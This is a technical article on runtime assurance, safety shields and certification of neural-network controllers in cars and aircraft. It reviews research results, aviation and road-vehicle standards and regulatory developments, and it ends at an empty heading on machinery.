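Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every checker. Suppose a road is either dry or icy, and holding the speed is safe only if it is dry. Let *α* be the probability that the checker allows an unsafe action on ice, and *β* the probability that it blocks holding the speed on a dry road. Let *δ* measure how much the sensor readings differ between the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

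*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

The checker decides from the readings alone, so its probability of allowing the action can be at most *δ* higher on a dry road than on an icy one. If *δ* is 0.3 and the designer accepts an *α* of 1%, the checker must block the safe action at least 69% of the time on dry roads. No algorithm using the same readings can do better. The designer can add a sensor that distinguishes ice from dry tarmac, which raises *δ*, or exclude icy roads from the operational design domain. The car can also choose an action that is safe on both surfaces, such as slowing down gently, or hand over to its fallback.

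Wan and colleagues also found a problem with planners that try again after a rejection. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, its errors are independent, and every proposal happens to be unsafe. The probability that it accepts at least one of *k* proposals is

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. Planners that generate many candidate trajectories may do exactly this. If the checker always makes the same error on every proposal, retrying adds no risk, but a designer can't count on that.

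The proposed remedy is to use a fixed rule to calculate the whole set of allowed actions from the estimated state before looking at any proposal. If the true state is within the estimated range, every action in the set is safe, no matter how many proposals the planner makes. Engineers can then replace the planner without repeating the safety argument. The results are purely mathematical, and the paper doesn't test them on a machine.

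### A hazard that the rules leave out

A shield can enforce a specification perfectly and still allow harm that the specification doesn't cover. For example, a robot arm with limits on its speed, force and distance from people can tip hot coffee over a laptop without breaking any of those limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes how omitted constraints and hidden preconditions can make a plausible plan unsafe. The harm may appear only many steps after the mistake.

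Searching for failures in simulation won't reveal a missing rule, because the search only measures how close each run comes to breaking the existing rules. To find one, people have to examine runs that passed every check and learn from incidents on the road.

One such case is under official investigation. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. Waymo told the agency that it had corrected the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December.

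In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo's software fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and its recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*.

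NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and the query is not a finding of fault. A missing rule, a failure to recognise the bus and a wrong prediction that the bus was about to leave would each need a different correction. But the case shows that engineers can't assume a corrected rule works until someone has counted incidents after the correction.

### When stopping is the hazard

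Many supervisors and shields treat a standstill as the safe end of every backup plan. The Cruise crash showed that stopping in the middle of a junction can be unsafe. A better specification counts a stop as safe only outside junctions, level crossings and motorway lanes with moving traffic. The car may then enter a junction only if it can get across, so its backup plan inside the junction is to keep driving.

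For example, a car 5 metres long needs 5 metres of free road on the far side of a 12-metre-wide junction before it enters. It has to travel 17 metres to clear the junction, which takes 2.4 seconds at 7 metres a second. The software must predict that the far side will stay free for that long, whereas a plan to stop needs no such prediction. In heavy traffic, other drivers may keep filling the space, so the car could wait a long time.

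*SAFe-Copilot* (2025) argues that human-like driving often needs controlled deviations from strict rules to keep traffic safe and moving. It uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together, to weigh a human driver's plan against the automated one. This is more flexible than a fixed list of exceptions, but if a network decides when a rule applies, a proof that assumes the rule always holds no longer works. Written exceptions, ranked as in a rulebook, seem safer for cases designers can foresee.

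### When the shield won't let the machine finish

Allowing for weak brakes, sensor errors and unsafe stopping places leaves fewer permitted actions, and eventually there may be none. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this a stuck state. They use conformal prediction to find a set of states that probably includes the true one, and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. They suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning and ending automatic control. That is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop and wait for a person, but not for one in flight.

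*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measured how often shields get stuck. Its shield uses the history of readings to track the probability of each possible state. The perception network's error rates are estimated from limited data, so the shield represents them as ranges. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe exceeds a threshold for every error rate in those ranges. For example, if turning right is safe only left of the centre line, and the probability that the aircraft is there is between 54% and 87%, a shield with a 60% threshold blocks the turn.

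They compared this with simpler shields in 200 simulated runs per setting, choosing for each shield the threshold with the fewest failures:

| What the shield uses | Taxiing aircraft: failed / stuck / finished | Grid with obstacles: failed / stuck / finished |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1–2% / 98–99% / about 0% |
| History, with one estimate of the error rates | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52% / 32% |
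| History, with the worst error rates in the ranges | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 6% / 80% / 14% |

The shield that uses only the current reading rarely fails because it hardly lets the machine move. Allowing for the worst error rates reduced failures in both tasks, but it more than halved the number of finished runs on the grid. The aircraft finished no fewer runs. The calculation was impractical for the two larger tasks, which have 82 and 344 states.

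Even the best of these results would be unacceptable for a real aircraft. With a threshold of 95%, the formal guarantee is only a 36% (0.95²⁰) probability of staying safe for 20 steps, although 66% of simulated runs avoided failure. The guarantee also assumes that the true error rates lie within the measured ranges, which may not be true in new weather.

A shield can become less cautious if it learns about the situation while operating. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studied a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be walking or riding a Segway and may be heading for any of nine destinations. A standard shield allows for every movement the person could make. Hu's shield uses observations of the person to drop combinations of travel mode and destination that have become unlikely, and plans only for the movements that fit the remaining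 ones.

In 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained to mislead the car, this filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and let it complete its task in 99.8%. With the standard filter, the rates were 77.7% and 37.6%. Surprisingly, the standard filter was less safe even though it is more cautious. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from a state inside its safe set, so probably either the neural network that approximates it made errors or some trials started outside the set.

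Hu then tested the new filter in 20,000 more simulated runs, of which 438 were unsafe. This result certifies a safety level of 97.34% with very high confidence. The car had misjudged the person's possible movements in 475 of the runs, and 338 of those were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, only 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe.

Hu therefore trained a second network to predict, at the start of an encounter, whether the car will judge the person correctly. If it predicts a misjudgment, the car hands control to a human or a more cautious filter. In a test, the network rejected 4.67% of starting situations. Of 20,000 runs from accepted situations, 107 were unsafe, which raised the certified level to 99.21%. This figure excludes rejected encounters, so overall safety also depends on how well the human or backup filter handles them. The car had misjudged the person in 101 of the 107 unsafe runs, which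 suggests that better inference would help more than a better filter.

The certificate applies only to people who behave like the simulated one. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than the simulated one, and probably fewer, but the proof does not show this.

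## What do aviation authorities require?

An aviation authority has to approve an aircraft's software before an airline can carry passengers on the aircraft. EASA does this in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does it in the United States. Both have decades of experience with software that people wrote line by line, so the rule-based part of a hybrid has a well-known route to approval. Most of the requirements for the learned part are still drafts.

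### How conventional airborne software is certified

The process starts with the consequences of failure. Engineers list what each function could do wrong in each phase of flight, and how badly this would affect the aircraft and the people on board. The worst effect determines a development assurance level from A to E. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a higher level means more objectives to meet and more thorough tests:

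| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

At the stricter levels, developers break the system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from. They have to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They derive the tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If the tests don't run some of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

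Suppose a program may raise the spoilers after landing only if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is below 10 feet and the throttles are idle. These three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations. Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time and the other two true.

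Engineers calculate failure rates for physical parts, and a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Nobody can measure such a low rate for software, so authorities require a stricter development process instead.

### Why a trained network does not fit

The code of a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds. The network's behavior depends on the numbers that training produced, and Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that nothing in the code can be traced to a requirement. A single image runs almost every line of the loop, so a few tests can reach full coverage and still reveal almost nothing about how the network treats other images.

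The difficulty begins at the low-level requirements. An engineer can require a network to calculate the angle between an aircraft and the runway's centre line, but can't work out from this what any one neuron should do. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) treats the algorithm that the network learns from its training data as the counterpart of the low-level requirements. The quality of that data then matters as much as the quality of the requirements does in ordinary software.

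In a case study of a network that recognises airport runway signs, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel similarly found that several key aspects of machine learning are incompatible with the existing standards. A developer therefore has to give the authority a different reason to believe that the aircraft is safe.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. It starts with one claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until a test, proof or review can support each directly. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that connects them and circles for evidence. British authorities use such arguments for nuclear plants and military aircraft, according to Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*.

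In a hybrid, the argument can keep safety and performance apart. Suppose a network steers an unmanned survey aircraft, and a shield has to keep the aircraft inside its permitted area. The claims might be:

| Claim | Supports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every command from the network goes through the shield | Safety | Analysis of the software and wiring |
| The shield passes only commands after which the aircraft can still turn back in time | Safety | Mathematical proof, expert review |
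| The aircraft turns as tightly as the proof assumes, in winds of up to 10 m/s | Safety | Flight tests, a wind limit for take-off |
| The measured position is right to within 5 metres | Safety | Comparison with a more accurate reference |
| The shield always finishes in time | Safety | Worst-case timing on the flight computer |
| The network covers the area quickly | Performance | Simulation and trial flights |

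If the team retrains the network and changes nothing else, only the last claim needs new evidence.

The argument is only as good as its weakest safety claim. If the aircraft flies at 25 m/s and banks at 30 degrees, its turning radius is

*v*² / (*g* tan 30°) = 110 metres.

In a 10 m/s wind blowing straight at the boundary, the aircraft needs about 190 metres to stop getting closer, even if it banks instantly. In a 15 m/s wind it needs about 235 metres. A shield designed for the weaker wind could let the aircraft cross the boundary by about 45 metres in the stronger wind, even though the proof in the second row is still correct. Reviewers therefore have to examine the wind limit as carefully as the mathematics.

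### A neural controller under US military criteria

Rowanhill and colleagues developed such an argument for a neural network whose commands pass through a shield based on control barrier functions. They wanted to satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, whose authors had not foreseen this kind of shield. The criteria implicitly assume that engineers can verify the controller directly. In symbols, the usual argument is

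*C* and *V*, therefore the vehicle is safe,

where *C* stands for the verified properties of the controller and *V* for those of the vehicle. With a shield it becomes

*C*′ and *R* and *V*′, therefore the vehicle is safe,

where *R* stands for the verified properties of the shield, and *C*′ and *V*′ are sets of properties that may be easier to verify than *C* and *V*.

The team went through the criteria for control software in two sections of the handbook. Wherever the handbook's own method of compliance was practicable, they kept it. Two criteria remained for which it was not, because nobody can verify a complex network's behaviour completely:

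- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument satisfies this only in part, because it covers only those hazards that the shield's constraints prevent.
- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function. Here the team found no such limitation.

The argument for both criteria uses the same induction as the argument for the safe set. The developer has to show that the barrier functions are correct and that the shield can satisfy all of them at once.

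A developer who uses the argument must supply 51 pieces of evidence. The largest group is 11 mathematical proofs and analyses, and many of the other pieces concern the simulations and whether their inputs are realistic. To support a single barrier function, the developer needs, among other things, a specification that the authority has signed off, a table of the largest disturbances, and tests of extreme cases.

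This is a useful template, but the architecture is abstract, and the team did not collect the evidence for a particular aircraft. They also had no time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on the vehicle's systems and control behaviour. They treat the network's control function as safety-critical even with the shield in place.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, asked what could go wrong in a planned flight test of this arrangement. A network would steer an aircraft into formation with a piloted one, while a shield prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside the test area. They used a method that examines each command in four ways. For a shield's command to turn away from the other aircraft, these would be:

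1. The shield gives the command when the turn is itself dangerous.
2. It fails to give the command when the aircraft needs to turn.
3. It gives the command too early or too late.
4. It holds the turn for too long or too short a time.

This method can find hazards even if no part has broken. For example, a shield that works as designed may still turn the aircraft away from a second aircraft and into the path of a third.

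The flight test plan included safeguards besides the shield. The test aircraft would have its own limits on speed and manoeuvres, well inside what the airframe can withstand, and would switch off both the network and the shield if they exceeded those limits. A safety pilot could take over at any time, though an unmanned aircraft in service would not have one. The aircraft would fly only by day and in good visibility, and the first flights could use a simulated lead aircraft.

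### A standard for runtime assurance

Civil aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2021 version and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The 2021 version extended the standard from unmanned aircraft to aircraft in general.

The standard describes how to limit the behaviour of a "complex function", which is any part that engineers can't verify well enough by the usual methods, such as a neural network. Developers surround it with a monitor, a switch and a recovery function, as in a Simplex system, and must build these three parts as rigorously as the hazard requires. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US fighter jets contains no machine learning, but it follows the same principle, with the human pilot as the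 part that nobody can verify.

The standard doesn't specify how a developer should choose the safe limits or prove that the recovery function works for a particular aircraft. An authority also has to accept the standard as a way to meet its own rules.

Developers can test the monitor and recovery function by deliberately pairing them with a defective network, since a good network would rarely trigger them. Collins Aerospace (2023) did this with a collision avoidance system, which it also tested with moving storm cells.

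### Europe's framework

EASA is instead trying to establish how much trust the learned component itself deserves, which it calls learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA turns this into a W by adding a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying what it learned. Engineers then build the trained model into the aircraft's software and test it again. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's latest concept paper, the operational design domain (the conditions for which the network was trained and tested) partly replaces tracing outputs to requirements.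 A developer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred within those conditions.

EASA also sorts applications by how much authority the AI has. An overview that EASA (2026) wrote for Asian and Pacific authorities sets out four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person, who makes the decisions.
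- **Level 2:** the AI decides and acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** the AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A system that only advises the pilot is at Level 1, but wrong advice during a landing could still be catastrophic.

Three documents contain most of the framework:

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status |
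|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance |

Issue 2 gives developers early notice of what EASA is likely to expect and applies parts of the guidance to examples such as a visual landing system and automatic taxiing. It also reports that some applicants are moving back towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards.

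EASA's notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, is the first step towards binding rules. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning, knowledge-based methods, hybrid AI and generative AI later. The proposal is general, and a second one is meant to apply it to each area of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

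Proposed Issue 3 completes the technical scope EASA had planned for its concept papers. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026, and its document library still listed it as a proposal in early December.

EASA is covering these techniques in stages, so only some hybrids fit its November 2025 proposal. A collision-avoidance network with a Safety Net can fit if it advises a pilot, because the network learns from a complete table of correct answers, which is supervised learning. A controller that learned by trial and error, as many shielded controllers did, doesn't fit. If it also flies without human oversight, it is at Level 3, which the proposal doesn't cover either.

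Authorities can approve a new kind of design before general rules exist by setting a special condition, which is an extra requirement for features that existing rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022) is one example. By 2023, EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A certification project is not yet an approval. EASA's September 2026 overview describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring, and names no approved product.

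SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and certifying AI in aviation. EASA expects such standards to help provide practical methods for meeting its objectives. The working group published a statement of concerns in 2021. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date.

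### When rules count as AI

The rule-based part of a hybrid may count as AI. Proposed Issue 3 distinguishes ordinary rule-based software from logic- and knowledge-based AI, also called symbolic AI. In ordinary software, people write every rule into the code, and a reviewer can trace each one. A knowledge-based system instead uses a reasoning engine to derive conclusions from facts and relationships that people have written down.

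For example, a program that shuts down an engine when its temperature exceeds a limit is ordinary software. A knowledge-based system might contain one statement that falling oil pressure with rising temperature suggests a leak, and another that an engine with a suspected leak shouldn't run at full power. It can combine the two and recommend less power when oil pressure falls and temperature rises, although nobody wrote that rule. With thousands of statements, people can't foresee every conclusion, so reviewing the statements one by one isn't enough.

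Most supervisors and shields compare a few measurements with a fixed formula, so they should count as ordinary software. EASA uses the term "hybrid AI" for a combination of different AI techniques. A neural network with an ordinary supervisor therefore probably isn't hybrid AI, and the planned delay for hybrid AI wouldn't apply to it. A network that feeds a reasoning engine would count as hybrid AI.

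Proposed Issue 3 also introduces something similar to a supervisor. At Level 3, an independent "operational oversight system" may take over from the person who would otherwise watch the AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls this delegated oversight, as opposed to remote oversight, where a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. A supervisor that only enforces a minimum distance may not fully replace a human observer, who would also notice a mission going wrong in ways that break no rule.

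### The position in the United States

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in August 2024. Paul and colleagues cite its guidance that developers should use existing standards where appropriate and possible. For software that these standards can't cover, the FAA and NASA are considering a more general approach based on three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is what the users need.
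- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues, who work for General Electric companies, tested this approach in a July 2026 study that the FAA sponsored but that is not FAA policy. It concerns a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. A conventional computer combines the estimates and steers. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the team assigned the system to level A. They propose to certify the networks through the three properties and to allow existing standards for everything else.

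Innocuity was the hardest property to show, because nobody can tell which parts of a network are needed to meet a requirement. The team instead looked for ways the network could contribute to an accident, and wrote a requirement to guard against each one. Even a well-trained network will sometimes give a wrong answer for a normal image, and nothing inside the network can detect this. The team therefore added a requirement that the conventional computer announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

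This would catch independent errors, but not errors that the cameras share. The example network had learned from about 179,000 flight-simulator images of one runway. Its squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under an overcast sky. If all three cameras look at the same dark runway and their networks learned from similar data, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the computer would give no warning. Paul and colleagues describe the triple arrangement as a simple illustration and list unsolved problems, such as how to quantify a network's probability of failure and how to recognise images too unlike the training data.

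### Should a supervisor lower the level demanded of the network?

Under ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, developers already get some credit for independent protection. If a catastrophic failure can happen only when two independent functions both fail, the developer may build one to level A and the other to level C. This reduction is one level too small to help with a network, because level C still requires low-level requirements and code that traces to them, which a network can't provide. Level D relies mainly on tests against high-level requirements, which a network could pass.

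A stronger argument for lowering the level is that evidence about the network's training adds nothing to the safety claim if the proof about the shield does not depend on the network. In its overview, EASA accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The overview does not apply this reasoning to networks that fly an aircraft.

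But a real supervisor can fail, and a worse network gives it more opportunities to do so. Suppose the supervisor or its fallback fails in one out of 10,000 takeovers, and the aircraft has to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. If takeovers fail independently, the network may then make an unsafe proposal at most once per 100,000 hours:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 hours without an unsafe proposal and 30,000 takeovers without a failure. Testing the whole aircraft directly would take 3 billion hours. If the network made an unsafe proposal every hour, the developer would need 3 billion successful takeovers, so adding the supervisor would not reduce the testing needed.

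It therefore seems reasonable for an authority to relax, but not remove, its requirements for a network that a verified supervisor monitors. The authority could stop requiring that the network's behaviour be traced to requirements, and limit how often the network may trigger a takeover. It would also have to examine the hazards that the supervisor doesn't cover, as the military criteria showed.

EASA's Proposed Issue 3 contains another way to lower the assurance level, one that does not depend on a supervisor. If an AI system is shown to make flying safer overall, its level may be reduced by one, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. A network that warns pilots of a hazard they would otherwise miss might qualify.

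None of this helps much when the supervisor gets the aircraft's position from a neural network. Unless the supervisor has another source of position data, such as the radio beam of an instrument landing system, that network has to meet the full assurance level itself.

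## What do the rules for road vehicles and machinery require?

Before an automated vehicle can be sold in the European Union or Japan, an authority must approve that type of vehicle (type approval). In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no federal regulation of automated driving yet.

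American manufacturers therefore don't have to convince the federal government that their driving software is safe before they use it, although some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls, as it did over Waymo and the school buses. Many of the existing standards also assume that a car has a driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed 81 standards to see how they apply to new designs, particularly automated ones.

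### The new UN regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), they contain the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with self-certification, but each country has to write it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't do so only has to notify the forum and explain why. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

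Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

It has four main requirements:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do |
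|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run an audited process for managing safety, from development until the vehicles leave the road |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Tests | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulator is credible |
| In-service monitoring | Record safety-relevant data, investigate incidents and report them to the authority |

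The safety case is the same thing as the assurance case in the aviation section. A Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to UNECE session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley found no numerical performance limits in the January draft and no requirement to use a particular technology. A manufacturer may therefore use a single network or a hybrid, as long as the safety case is convincing.

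"Competent" still has to be defined in a way an assessor can check. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) mentions one way to measure it, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. The EU's 2022 type-approval rules suggest an indicative target of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation, but let manufacturers argue for a different measure.

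Authorities can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. UNECE is preparing a guidance document that will explain how, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Under one proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer would repeat any test that the vehicle appeared to fail. If its results matched the authority's, the manufacturer would have to develop a remedy. If they didn't, the two sides would discuss the difference. This seems fair to manufacturers, but a rare failure may not recur in the repeat test, and the authority would then have to decide how much weight to give a single failure.

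The regulation also requires a vehicle to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop, when it can't continue. Manufacturers have to report cases where the vehicle fails to reach this condition. But in April the engineering organisation SAE pointed out, in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place. This requirement would not cover a car that stopped on a level crossing, for example, which repeats the mistake of treating every standstill as safe.

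Work on a second phase has begun. In October, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end networks need separate requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan is concerned that investigators can't see how such a network reached a decision, may be unable to reproduce it, and will struggle to find the cause of a crash. A hybrid eases the last problem a little, because its log can record which plan the checker received and which rule it applied.

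### National rules alongside it

The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles cover safety management systems, criteria for judging simulation results and reports on vehicles in use. They limit most manufacturers to small series, which Europalov gives as 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. An amendment lifted this limit for automated valet parking on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Valet parking is a sensible place to start because a car that parks itself moves slowly and can usually stop without creating a new hazard.

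According to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles*, Britain is adding a separate authorisation step after type approval to show that a vehicle can drive safely and legally without a driver. Continued monitoring follows. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

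### What the technical standards add

A safety case needs evidence, and manufacturers get much of its structure from four technical documents:

| Document | What it deals with | What it adds to a hybrid's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm caused by faults in electronics and software | A grade for each hazard, and rules for dividing a requirement between parts |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing is broken | Known situations that lead to wrong behaviour, and a search for unknown ones |
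| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Requirements for the training data, the model and its errors |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | A long list of topics the case must address, and measures that show when a claim is false |

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If a loose connector cut off the camera, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If the camera worked but low sun blinded it, the failure falls under ISO 21448. Cruise's left turn also falls under ISO 21448, because the software made a wrong prediction without any reported fault. If the network had seen too few people with umbrellas during training, following ISO/PAS 8800 should have revealed the gap in the data. UL 4600 would have required the manufacturer to write down why it believed the car detects pedestrians well enough, and to choose a measurement that could prove that belief wrong.

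ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but only for faults. A working group at MISRA, which publishes guidelines for vehicle software, wrote guidance on this narrower kind of safety case in 2019. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes how the group has since been extending its work to highly automated vehicles. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for the vehicle. It is probably most useful for finding omissions, but a manufacturer can cover every topic on its list and still have weak evidence for some of them.

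### Splitting a requirement between a planner and a checker

ISO 26262 grades each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could prevent the harm. A driverless car failing to brake for an obstacle gets the highest rating on all three, and therefore grade D, because people may die, the situation is common and nobody on board can take over. If an attentive driver could normally prevent the crash, the grade would be C.

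ISO 26262 lets engineers split a grade D requirement between two independent parts. They may build one part to C and the other to A, both to B, or one to D and the other to QM. QM (quality management) means ordinary good practice with no further demands from the standard.

Suppose the requirement is that the car must never follow a trajectory on which it couldn't stop before an obstacle. Splitting it into B and B looks attractive, because both parts get an easier grade. But the learned planner would then need software requirements that engineers can trace into its design, and a network can't provide those, as aviation authorities have also found. The practical split is this:

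| Part | Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | QM | Propose trajectories on which the car can stop in time |
| Rule-based checker | D | Block every other trajectory, and brake if no acceptable one arrives in time |

Each part has to meet the original requirement on its own. The checker does so if its stopping rule is correct, it has the distance to the obstacle and it can apply the brakes. Grade D still applies to tests of the two parts together and to the limits on random hardware failures.

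The split is valid only if no single failure can defeat both parts. Engineers have to look for such failures in a dependent-failure analysis, which for this car might find the following:

| What the parts share | How both can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The list of detected objects | A pedestrian is missing, so the planner drives on and the checker approves | A second sensor and detection method for the checker |
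| A processor | The planner uses up the computing time, so the checker reacts too late | Guaranteed time and protected memory for the checker |
| A power cable | Damage to it switches off several sensors, an example from Claytex's *AVS #6* | Separate cables and power supplies |
| An assumed braking rate | Both expect dry-road braking on a wet road | A cautious value that the team has measured |

The shared object list is the hardest to deal with, because it means the perception system itself has to meet grade D, the grade the team was trying to avoid for a network. The same problem arises when an aircraft supervisor gets its position from a network.

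One solution is to give the planner and the checker separate perception too. The planner keeps its cameras and network, while the checker uses a laser scanner and a simple rule that treats anything solid in the car's path as an obstacle, without needing to recognise a pedestrian. But the car will also brake needlessly for heavy spray or a drifting plastic bag. The second sensor also has to suit the hazard. Many car radars would be little help against a stationary obstacle, because they ignore such objects so that the car won't brake for bridges and manhole covers.

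Even a valid split covers only faults, and a network that misses a pedestrian in low sun is working as trained. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, but it has no grades and no rule for splitting them, so the team has to show with data that the camera and the scanner rarely miss the same obstacle. I expect this to be the weakest claim in many safety cases, because the conditions that matter most, such as fog, impair both sensors.

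The problem grows when different companies supply the parts. In October, Britain put forward initial ideas for approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several carmakers. GlobalAutoRegs lists the drawbacks raised in the British paper, including unclear legal responsibility and suppliers who withhold information. A carmaker that buys a planner from one company and a checker from another can't rule out that the two share training data or software unless both companies disclose what they used.

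### Machinery and robots

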